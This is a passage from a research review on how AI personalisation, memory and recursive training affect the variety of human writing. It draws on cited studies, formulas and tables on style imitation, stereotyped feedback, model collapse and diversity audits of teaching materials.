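where c is conformity. At c = 0, authors ignore the AI's style, and at c = 1 they adopt it completely. If everyone uses the same AI, qᵢ is the same for all of them and cancels out when we subtract one author's style from another's:

pᵢ − pⱼ = (1 − c)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

A personalised AI learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. Its style settles at

qᵢ = ρpᵢ + (1 − ρ)P

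where P is the average style of the population and ρ is the degree of personalisation. Substituting this into the first equation and subtracting again gives

pᵢ − pⱼ = [(1 − c) / (1 − ρc)] × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

With c = 0.5, a shared model shrinks the differences between users to 50% of their preferred size. Personalisation with ρ = 2/3 keeps them at 0.5/(1 − 1/3), or 75%, so the variance between users is 56% of its preferred level instead of 25%. When people conform more, personalisation increases the differences by a larger factor but leaves more of the loss in place. At c = 0.9, the same ρ raises the differences from 10% of their preferred size to 25%.

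Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with ten stylistic features, this time letting conformity vary between authors. They measured diversity by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors, which is 0 when two styles are identical. Diversity after 200 rounds rose from about 0.057 at ρ = 0 to 0.171 at ρ = 1. They chose the settings to compare types of AI and did not calibrate them to real users, so this threefold increase does not predict the size of the effect in practice.

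At ρ = 1, the formula restores the full difference between authors for any c below 1, because each author conforms to a copy of their own style. This works only if the AI can reproduce that style. The formula also covers only style, so people could keep their own sentence rhythms while all making the same argument.

### Whether AI can write like a particular person

Wang and colleagues tested how well models imitate individual writers, using texts by 400 everyday writers. They gave each model a summary of something the person had written, with or without five other samples of that person's writing, and asked for a new text. A classifier then predicted whether the new text and the original had the same author. The table shows the share of new texts classified as having the same author, as a range across the four models tested both with and without the samples.

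| Type of text | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high scores for news and email are weaker evidence of style imitation than they seem, because the classifier accepted most of those texts even when the model had not been given any of the author's writing. The classifier probably also recognises typical subjects and formats. Writing samples helped in all four genres, but about four in five imitations of bloggers, whose writing is informal and varied, still failed.

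Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference, so they combine evidence about a user less well than in the ideal formula. The choice of samples mattered more. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text, the right email author was among a second classifier's top five guesses only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for random samples. Retrieval systems normally pick the most similar documents, so they may pick poor examples of the user's style.

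Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the results were no more encouraging for six models available in January 2026. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested them on 100 people whose Amazon reviews were very consistent in style, which should have made the writers easy to imitate. Each model received three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's reviews, measured with an embedding of writing style, was below the threshold that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.

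Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. GPT 5.2's imitations were further from their targets (0.45) than two reviews by different people were from each other (0.37 on average). Most models' reviews also formed their own clusters, far from the human reviews. Different users of one of these models would therefore still sound like the model and like one another.

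Gemini's better score came largely from copying. Given a simple prompt, it reused 743 sentences word for word across the 100 authors. It still reused 690 when the prompt explicitly told it not to copy. The authors themselves had repeated only 58 sentences between one half of their reviews and the other. Copying makes users' texts differ, but it repeats what each person has already written, so anyone testing a personalised product should check for it.

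Training a model on one author's work is far more effective than prompting alone, at least for authors who have written many books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared short excerpts by AI with excerpts by graduates of creative-writing programmes, both imitating the same well-known author. They first tested models given only instructions and examples, then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The figures for prompting are derived from the study's odds ratios.

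| Readers and question | Prompting only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning improved both style and quality. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the training removed habits common to all the model's writing. The 30 fine-tuned models therefore probably differ more from one another than 30 prompted ones would. But the readers compared AI with human imitators, so the experiment didn't directly measure how much the models differ from one another.

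A lack of data is a bigger obstacle to training a model for each user than cost. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The amount of training text made little difference to the results, but every author in the study had published books. At $25 per million tokens, even the least expensive training run covered nearly 0.9 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 emails of 300 words if the model went through the text once. Wang and colleagues consider fine-tuning for each user impractical because most people supply only a few samples and separate models are expensive to maintain at scale.

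### Satisfied users and varied writing

PersonaMail, a product for writing emails, could please every user without anyone knowing whether it had made their writing more varied. It prompts the user for details of the relationship and situation behind an email, such as how well they know the recipient and who has more power. The user can save these settings for similar emails. A "stylebook" also stores the user's edits with the reasons for them, and offers the same changes in new drafts.

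Yao and colleagues had 16 people write a difficult email with Gemini and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail. All the ratings came from the participants themselves.

| Measure | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of first draft (out of 7) | 4.31 | 5.81 |
| Quality after revision (out of 7) | 6.12 | 6.94 |
| Mental effort (out of 10) | 5.18 | 3.91 |
| Time for the first email | 15 min 24 s | 17 min 51 s |
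| Average time for later emails | – | 8 min 55 s |

People saved time on later emails, which is the benefit personalisation is meant to provide. They considered about 11 factors per email but had to change only 1.6 of the saved settings on average. However, everyone used Gemini and Gmail first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The ratings also don't show whether the 16 people's emails became less alike, or whether they resembled what each person would have written alone. Saved settings could also make one person's emails more uniform.

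A larger experiment, reported in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), had 331 people develop a marketing plan with a personalised, partly personalised or generic assistant. Those with the personalised assistant produced better campaigns and trusted the AI more. Both results are good reasons to personalise, but they have the same limitation as the earlier findings, because neither measures how much the campaigns differed.

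In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) did measure variation between users, though in editing rather than automatic personalisation. They asked 81 people to write personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies. The participants wrote some of the texts alone. For others, they took a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their notes and edited it, trying to make it sound like themselves.

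The edits moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to each person's style, and closer to that person's style than to other people's. But the edited texts were still more like AI writing than like the person's unassisted writing. They were also 1.4 standard deviations more alike across people than the unassisted texts. On average, one person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's unassisted writing.

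The participants, however, felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of AI did find their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were no less satisfied with them. A company that judges personalisation by asking users whether the result sounds like them could therefore miss most of the remaining sameness.

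Even a user who judges perfectly well has too little reason to preserve variety. Thejaswi and colleagues show this with a game in which authors using a shared model choose how much to conform. Each author gains b from writing close to the AI's norm, loses a by departing from their own style, and gains d from standing out. If these values are the same for everyone and b is greater than 2d, the level of conformity that authors choose and the level that would be best for the group are

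chosen c = (b − d) / (b − d + a)

best c = (b − 2d) / (b − 2d + a)

For b = 3 and a = d = 1, authors choose a conformity of 2/3, while the group would do best at 1/2. This is because an author who keeps a distinctive style also makes everyone else more distinctive by contrast, but gets no reward for that benefit to others. The payoffs are assumptions, but experiments show a similar conflict. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that a shared AI agent improved individual work and reduced effort, but variety across people fell as more of them used it. A company that sets the strength of personalisation by individual satisfaction alone may set it too low.

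### Stereotypes in place of individuals

Personalisation can also create differences between users that have nothing to do with them as individuals. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models to comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-old students in the United States. They left each essay unchanged but added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

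The models wrote more about correct English and family for students labelled Hispanic, more about respect and education for Asian students, and more about personal experience and leadership for Black students. Students labelled White got more comments on evidence and argument. The models were also more likely to write "I love" to girls. Several groups, including Black, Hispanic and Asian students and those with learning disabilities, received more praise and less useful criticism.

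To measure the shift, Tan, Phalen and Demszky listed the 20 words that best distinguished the comments for each label. The words typical of comments to Black students made up about 1.0% of the counted words when the prompt contained no information about the student, and 2.9% when the student was labelled Black. The share of words typical of comments to English learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7% when the student was labelled an English learner.

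All this would count as more variation between users on a diversity score, but the added variation is between groups, since two Black students with quite different essays would both be steered towards the same themes. The models are now old, with the newest from 2024, and the exact words typical of each ethnic group or gender differed a good deal between the two essay topics. Names such as Lakisha or Juan had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels, so leaving labels out of the profile would reduce the problem but not quite remove it.

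A fuller description of someone's background doesn't replace their own contribution. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, simulated writers based on the participants' real backgrounds still produced less varied writing than humans did. Raising the temperature and changing the prompts added variety only by producing broken text.

A profile should therefore record what a person has written, chosen or asked for, not what someone might guess from their ethnicity or gender. Developers can check for stereotyping by repeating the experiment on their own product, sending the same request with different labels to see whether the answer changes for no good reason. Some changes are justified, such as shorter sentences for a student with a reading disability who wants them. The student could ask for these directly, without the system assuming that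 they also need easier ideas.

### Narrower answers for each user

When memory works as intended, it can lead a chatbot to give one person the same kind of answer repeatedly. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested this with 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations, pairing each with a request in the same category but a different situation. For example, someone who prefers Python for one kind of cloud program might ask which language to use for something else, where Java or Go would also be sensible.

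They collected ten answers per request from six models, each with five memory systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an average of 3.67 distinct answers without memory, 3.54 when the prompt contained the full conversation history, and 2.16 to 2.81 with the memory systems. Across all the models, entropy was 34.7% lower with a memory system than with the full history. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of requests with memory, compared with 6% without it.

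The full history contained the same preference, so access to it wasn't enough to narrow the answers. But there the preference was one detail among dozens of unrelated conversations, whereas memory software picks it out and places it next to the request. The narrowing generally weakened when the stored history contained more unrelated conversations, which fits this explanation.

Simple remedies didn't close the gap. Telling the model to give diverse answers had little effect, and neither raising the temperature above 1 nor retrieving up to 20 memories restored the variety. Rewording the request ten ways helped, but it helped just as much without memory. Tan, Sun and colleagues chose requests that already drew varied answers, so the loss of variety may be smaller in everyday use.

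Sometimes the user wants narrower answers. Someone who always writes in Python may prefer not to hear about Go, and Tan, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable when a stored preference should apply. Because users have different preferences, memory could also increase variation between users while reducing variation within each user's answers. The benchmark measured only the reduction within each user's answers. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which compares generic and personalised AI agents that make choices for people, reports that using agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse.

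*Beyond Retrieval* warns against reducing a user with several plausible tastes to one narrow pattern. A product could avoid this by keeping separate profiles for different situations, as PersonaMail does for different recipients. It could also generate some of its suggestions without memory, which would show users something outside their usual range. Turning memory off for a single request is the simplest option, but users first have to realise that memory is affecting the answer.

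### Agreement, privacy and new users

An assistant's memory stores users' opinions as well as their tastes. Tan, Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who once complained about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that remembers the complaint may keep recommending negative stories about foreigners. If it recommends positive ones to someone with the opposite view, the two users will see very different news. Outputs will then vary more between users, but for the bad reason that each user's news is slanted towards their existing opinion.

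*OP-Bench* (2026) finds that models attend too much to the memories they retrieve, and that memory makes their language more deferential and agreeable. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted stored memories by area of life, such as work or health, instead of listing them together. Across seven models, the best version reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated areas by 8.8% on average, without making the answers less useful. The gain is modest, but the method requires no training. It doesn't stop a model from agreeing with a user's opinion on the topic at hand. A stricter rule would let memory affect tone, examples and format but not factual claims or the choice of evidence.

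Preserving a writer's style conflicts with protecting their privacy. Sourati and colleagues found that AI polishing hides clues to a writer's age or politics, but an assistant that preserves the writer's habits preserves those clues too. It could also help someone impersonate the writer, which is why Gupta and Ishihara, who work on forensic evidence, ran their test. The copying they found suggests that a system that retrieves old emails could also put a sentence written to a doctor into a message to an employer. Users can limit these risks by choosing a few samples they would be happy to see reused, provided the product doesn't collect everything else by default. They also need to be able to read and delete what it has stored.

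New users have no history, so they get the default output until the product learns something about them. Using data from similar users would pull each newcomer's output towards a group average, and grouping people by background would risk the stereotypes that Tan, Phalen and Demszky found. If two writing samples work about as well as ten, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, a new user can get most of what current prompting offers by pasting in two old emails. Reward models and per-user training need much more data and can wait until the user has supplied it.

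## Keeping variety when new models learn from AI-assisted text

Some of what people write with AI today will help to train the models they use in a few years. This retraining loop has five steps:

1. People write with a model, and many accept its default output or edit it lightly.
2. They publish the result alongside text that other people wrote alone.
3. Developers collect both kinds from the web, usually without knowing which is which, and filter them.
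4. A new model learns from whatever remains.
5. People write with the new model, and the cycle starts again.

AI-assisted text is already in the web data that new models learn from. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. This includes pages that AI only edited, so it doesn't measure the share of words that AI wrote. Human editing may not remove much of the model's influence. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that people improved AI-written abstracts but left them statistically different from human-written ones.

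### Model error and accepted defaults

The loop can reduce variety for two reasons. One is that each model copies its training data imperfectly, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. Suppose someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls. The new die can never roll a 2. (A fair die has a 16% chance of producing no 2 in ten rolls.) A model can lose a rare phrase in the same way, and top-p sampling removes more rare phrases when the model writes. The next model then learns from text that lacks them.

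The other reason is that people accept defaults. In Castro and colleagues' one-period model, this makes outputs converge even though the AI is unbiased. If those outputs become training data, the next AI model will underestimate how much people's preferences differ.

Larger samples and less truncation reduce copying errors but don't give users a reason to explain what they want. Fresh human writing helps with both problems. *Technohybridism* (2026) adds that people and institutions choose which AI-written text persists, and that these choices can have consequences even if nobody retrains a model.

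### The early collapse experiments

Model collapse is researchers' term for the progressive damage from repeated retraining. Unlike mode collapse, it develops over several generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues made the term famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then repeatedly trained new versions on the previous version's output. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions also produced text that the first model would never have produced.

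That experiment discarded the human data after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with accumulating it. They trained small models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model learned either from the new stories alone or from all the stories so far. Replacement raised the error on held-out stories round after round, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. Giving the replacement models more AI-written stories, to match the size of the accumulated set, only slowed the damage. Accumulation therefore helped because it kept the original data, not because the set was larger.

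However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, and prediction error doesn't measure variety, because a model can do well on average while losing uncommon features. For example, with accumulation, the experiment's image models still produced faces that varied in major ways, such as gender, but the faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out how much a model loses when rare items follow a power law, with the item at rank i having a probability proportional to i^(−β). A sample of T₀ examples covers the items down to roughly rank

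k ≈ T₀^(1/β)

If β is 1.5, a million examples cover about the 10,000 most common items. A second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn anything rarer, however much of that output it gets. After about a million examples, its error stops falling.

Mixing in a share π of the original data ends this plateau, but only after about k^β/π examples. That would be around 50 million examples with 2% original data. When Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on AI-written continuations of Wikipedia text, adding 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage, again measured by prediction error.

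### Mixtures closer to real training

By 2025, much of the disagreement was about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. They argue that future models are unlikely to become useless, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filters. But they expect some rare material to disappear, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

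*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) suggests that the rarest material would disappear first. In its mathematical analysis, the time a simple model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original corpus. A word that appeared five times would vanish about a thousand times sooner than one that appeared 5,000 times. This result applies to models that learn only from their predecessors' output, so adding fresh human text should delay the loss.

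Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran a more realistic loop for 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on a sample of the accumulated data, then added a mix of the model's output and new human posts to that data. With a collection of tweets, the output's embedding diversity barely changed when one sixteenth of the added text was AI-written. It fell further at one eighth and one quarter, and the losses levelled off at about one half.

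The outcome also depended on the data. One collection of Reddit posts lost clearly more diversity and quality than another. A model's output for one kind of site depended mainly on the human data from that kind of site, so human-written encyclopaedia articles would probably do little to keep forum posts varied.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, are more optimistic. They retrained a model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of its word sequences fell almost to zero, but with 10% real text in each round, the model kept most of it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on all the accumulated data approaches the true distribution. After t rounds, its distance from that distribution is at most proportional to

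t^(−min(p, α))

where α is the share of real data in each round and p is how fast the model would learn from real data alone. This guarantee is weak when α is small. At α = 0.1, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many rounds. At α = 0.5, it takes four times as many, provided p is at least as large. The theory also doesn't directly cover training with cross-entropy, which is the norm for language models.

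The kind of AI text matters as well as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that in a single round of large-scale training, mixing AI-rephrased text with natural text did not worsen performance. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch raised prediction error on several kinds of text, especially when training data was scarce. This may be because a rephrased page keeps the ideas of its human source, while a textbook passage contains only the ideas the model tends to produce. But this study also measured prediction error, so we can't tell whether the resulting models would give users a wider range of answers.

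### When every generation accepts the default

These experiments feed a model's output straight into the next round, without users who decide how much to tell the model. Castro and colleagues include such users in their theoretical model. In its multi-generation version, the outputs people produce in one round become the AI's estimate of what people want in the next.

| Assumptions | What happens to the outputs |
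|---|---|
| Everyone uses the AI, and preferences have a maximum distance from the mean | All outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds |
| Everyone uses the AI, and preferences have no maximum distance but finite variance | Outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, but their variance may still shrink towards zero |
| Everyone uses the AI, and extreme preferences are common enough to make the variance infinite | The variance stays infinite |
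| People can also work alone at a fixed cost | The variance may rise and fall but stays above a positive floor |

Collapse happens in the bounded case because an AI with a narrower belief gives less weight to what users tell it. Suppose a user's signal has a noise variance of 0.5. If the AI believes preferences have a variance of 1, it gives the signal a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it believes the variance is 0.1, the weight falls to 17%. To restore the 67% weight, the user would have to reduce the noise variance to 0.05, which takes nearly three times as much information (1.52 nats instead of 0.55). This simplified example assumes the AI's belief stays normally distributed.

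The benefit of making that effort is limited if nobody's preference is further than B from the mean, because the mismatch from accepting the default is then at most B². Eventually even the most unusual people find that explaining themselves takes more effort than the better match is worth. In an unbounded population, there is always someone for whom the default is bad enough to justify the effort.

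The bounded case may seem more realistic, since every real population has a most unusual person, but the theorem doesn't establish how many rounds collapse takes. Collapse would have little practical importance if it took thousands of model generations. For a normally distributed population, Castro and colleagues believe that the variance shrinks to zero, but they have not proved it. Their simulations can't settle this, because a computer has to cut off the distribution's tails.

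People who work without AI prevent variety from collapsing completely. Someone at distance θ from the mean loses θ² by accepting a completely uniform output, so they will work alone if doing so means a smaller loss. In a normal population with a variance of 1, about 16% of people would work alone if it meant a loss of 2, but only about 0.16% if it meant a loss of 10. In the simulations, variety falls until the most unusual people stop using the AI. Their work then widens the next model's prior, which brings them back to the AI, and variety starts to fall again.

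This safeguard works only if their writing reaches the training data. It also weakens if they lose the ability to work without AI, and it offers less protection for tasks that take a lot of work to do by hand, such as making a detailed image.

Making the AI easier to instruct can also help, but the timing matters. Castro and colleagues prove that some sequences of reductions in the effort this takes restore the full variance of preferences, even though the effort never reaches zero. With bounded preferences, other sequences in which the effort also falls towards zero end in complete collapse. Once the AI's estimate of users' preferences has no variation left, its output no longer depends on what they tell it, so making it easier to instruct has no effect. The proof does not establish how fast a real company would have to improve its product.

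### Whose writing keeps the variance up

A developer could instead add human data in every round. Castro and colleagues simulated this using normally distributed preferences with an initial variance of 1. In the simulation, everyone used the AI and the interaction cost was 1.

| Human data added each round | Variance of outputs | Share of outputs at the default |
|---|---|---|
| From the most unusual 1% of people | 0.57 | About 60% |
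| From the middle 50% of people | 0.05 | About 80% |

The middle 50% contained fifty times as much human data as the unusual 1% but sustained less than a tenth as much variance. This difference must come from how the AI and its users respond, because the two samples directly add nearly the same variance to the training data. By the formula for a normal distribution, the unusual 1% contributes about 0.08 and the middle 50% about 0.07. An AI that has seen a few very unusual examples gives more weight to an unusual request, so more people find it worthwhile to explain what they want.

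Dohmatob and colleagues reach a different conclusion about which tail data is best. They prove that adding examples from the tail removes the plateau only if those examples begin almost exactly where the model's knowledge ends. They call data from deeper in the tail "worthless", but this ignores constant factors, and such data can still reduce the error without eliminating it. In the earlier example, the model knows the 10,000 most common items. If the developer covered everything from rank 20,000 onwards, about 29% of the lost probability would still be missing. Starting at rank 1,000,000 would leave 90% missing.

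The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about learning. Dohmatob and colleagues treat each rare item as a separate fact, so learning one doesn't help the AI learn the others. Castro and colleagues place preferences on a line, where an extreme example also makes the AI more responsive to people between that extreme and the mean. The first assumption probably fits a rare dialect word better, while the second may be a better fit for a preference for very short sentences. A developer who doesn't know which assumption applies should collect moderately unusual work as well as extreme work.

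Real preferences also vary in many ways. If 50 features of writing varied independently, about 39% of people would be among the most unusual 1% on at least one of them. Someone with rare political views may write very conventional prose, so developers can't recruit a single group of unusual writers. They would have to choose the features that matter and recruit people from the unusual end of each one separately.

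In Castro and colleagues' model, every preference leads to competent work, but in a real corpus, rare text may be spam, a scanning error or instructions for causing harm. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 distinctive works and 30,000 pieces of rare junk. Selecting for rarity alone would pick up both, so three quarters of the selection would be junk. If a quality check then rejected 90% of the junk and kept 80% of the distinctive works, 8,000 good documents and 3,000 bad ones would remain. The sample would be much better, but the 2,000 distinctive works it lost might come mostly from one dialect or genre.

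### Reserves, provenance and filters

Developers who want human text can start with old archives, since the web contained almost no AI writing before 2022. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues say that leading laboratories already have such collections. *Context Collapse* (2026) recommends adding synthetic text to the original human text instead of overwriting it. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events, and it keeps whatever gaps it had. Wang, Niu and Li prove that if the real data has the same bias in every round, their models converge on the biased distribution. Developers therefore need new human writing as well as old, and Kovač and colleagues' results suggest collecting it separately for each genre.

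When developers commission or license new text, they can record where it came from and how someone produced it. A useful record would include the date and whether the writer worked alone, used AI for corrections or edited an AI draft. A "human" or "AI" label would hide these differences. Wang, Niu and Li leave the effects of text written jointly by people and AI as an open problem.

Text from the open web rarely comes with such a record, so developers have to estimate its origin. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector and used its scores to decide which texts to sample for training. This prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved their performance when there was enough human text.

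Detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than others, though. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the non-English AI text in a multilingual benchmark. Another mislabelled human text as AI less often than its rival on government and university sites, but more often on commercial ones. If a detector often mistakes one group's writing for AI text, using it to protect the variety of human writing will remove that group's work. Giving suspected AI text less weight in training is safer than deleting it, because the developer can correct the weight later.

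Choosing websites with little AI text has a similar drawback. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of pages on .gov domains and 6.1% on .edu domains contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 29.5% on .com. The share was 11.6% among the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked. But small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up much of the less linked group. A developer who kept only the well-linked sites would avoid much of the AI text but also lose the writing of many people who don't write like institutions.

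Developers need to keep auditing filters with each new model generation, because small losses compound. Suppose a filter keeps text in a rare style at only 90% of the rate for ordinary text. If each model reproduced its training data exactly and nobody added fresh examples, the style would fall to about 59% of its original share after five rounds of filtering.

Counting documents in each category may not reveal a loss of variety. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing and accessories in which bags were rare. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. Borderline images had replaced some of the clearest examples. A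 dialect could lose its most typical writing in the same way, so an audit shouldn't rely on counts alone.

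## Checking that variety has returned and quality has held

A diversity score can rise merely because outputs differ superficially or contain wrong answers, so a convincing check has to rule out both explanations. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for writing maths problems and commenting on students' essays, two jobs that teachers now give to chatbots.

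### An audit of teaching materials

Their human reference set came from American schools. It contained 1,477 practice problems from the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum, covering 20 units from Grade 6 to the second high-school algebra course, and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced English teachers on 448 essays. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then wrote the same two kinds of text.

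Before comparing the texts, Tan, Nam and colleagues masked superficial differences. They used software to replace names, numbers and variables in the maths problems, and quotations and suggested wording in the comments, with general labels. Two comments that correct different spelling mistakes in the same way therefore become identical. The researchers also matched the number of model outputs to the number of human ones for each maths unit and writing assignment.

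Three AI judges then applied a minimum standard of quality, checking whether each maths problem was clear, solvable and relevant to its unit, and whether each comment was clear, accurate and helpful. The judges disagreed on 1,616 maths problems. People reviewed all of these and overturned the majority verdict in 26%, so a vote among AI judges is a poor way to settle the hard cases. For the comments, another model settled 37,056 disagreements. People checked 5,000 cases in which this model had overruled the majority, and agreed with the model 96% of the time.

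Even so, the floor seems to have favoured the models. Nearly all comments by GPT-5.2 and Gemini passed as accurate, compared with 89% of the teachers'. Some of the teachers' comments deserved to fail, such as "same comment as earlier". But the judges also tended to reject kinds of feedback that models seldom write, including friendly remarks and terse corrections like "comma after to". Excluding good comments of this kind would make the teachers look less varied than they were.

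With plain requests, every model's outputs were more alike than the human work. The table shows the average embedding similarity for three of the models; lower figures mean more variety. The last row shows Qwen after supervised fine-tuning on the human examples.

| Source | Maths | Maths, masked | Comments | Comments, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.347 | 0.479 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| GPT-5.2, plain request | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.369 | 0.409 |
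| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.391 | 0.528 | 0.316 | 0.351 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain request | 0.536 | 0.603 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.342 | 0.475 | 0.295 | 0.386 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain request | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.312 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.249 | 0.278 |

A simple way to read such figures is to ask how much of the gap between the AI and people a remedy has closed:

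recovery = (AI without the remedy − AI with it) / (AI without the remedy − people)

A recovery of 0 means no change, and 1 means the AI has reached the human level. In maths, verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, gave a recovery of 0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 1.03 for Gemini. Gemini's score also matched the human one after masking, so someone who checked only these results would report complete success.

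### What the students would be asked to do

Tan, Nam and colleagues got a different result when they sorted the maths problems by what a student has to do. An AI judge assigned each problem to one of nine types, and its labels agreed with a person's on 88% of a test sample. Computation, such as solving 3x + 5 = 20, made up 49% of the human problems and 81% of the models' problems. With diversity prompts (verbalized sampling or a request for answers that reflect different teaching values), the models' share fell to 64%, a recovery of 0.53 of the gap.

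The diversity prompts left the shares of the rare problem types almost unchanged. Under plain requests, less than 1% of the models' problems asked students to explain a mistake in someone's working, and less than 1% asked them to connect two representations of the same thing. Computation tasks and construction tasks, such as drawing a graph or writing an equation, together made up 96%. Much of the shift away from computation therefore probably went to construction, which was already the second most common type.

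These shares are averages over several models, so Gemini may have done better than the others. But its similarity score can't show whether it did, because two computation problems about different situations can have quite different embeddings. The diversity prompts did widen the vocabulary and vary the numbers in the problems more. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, masking removed 25% to 51% of the apparent improvement in Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording.

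Part of the gap in maths may also arise because the human authors wrote problems for individual lessons, while the models received only a summary of the whole unit. An author writing for a lesson on common mistakes, for example, would naturally write a problem about a mistake. The essay comments are a fairer test, since the models saw the same assignments and essays as the teachers.

The models were narrower there too. About 73% of their comments asked for a mechanical fix, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments. Direct corrections appeared in 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers'. Verbalized sampling lowered the similarity of Gemini's comments from 0.312 to 0.295, but the drop came entirely from quotations and suggested wording. With those masked, similarity rose from 0.380 to 0.386.

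A human reference set shows what people currently produce, which may not be the right target. Nearly half of the problems in the curriculum were computation problems, and Tan, Nam and colleagues describe the human materials as also constrained. A school that wants more reasoning tasks would have to set its own target.

### More variety after training, and worse comments

Tan, Nam and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half of the maths units and writing assignments, then tested them on the other half. SFT reduced embedding similarity by an average of 20.6%, and DPO, which trained the models to prefer the human version to a model's, reduced it by an average of 16.0%. The outputs were still 30% more alike than the human work after SFT and 38% more alike after DPO. Computation and construction still made up 96% of the maths problems.

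The training also affected how many outputs met the quality floor.

| Model and training | Solvable maths problems | Accurate comments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 92.6% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 94.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 98.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 98.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO | 95.8% | 81.1% |

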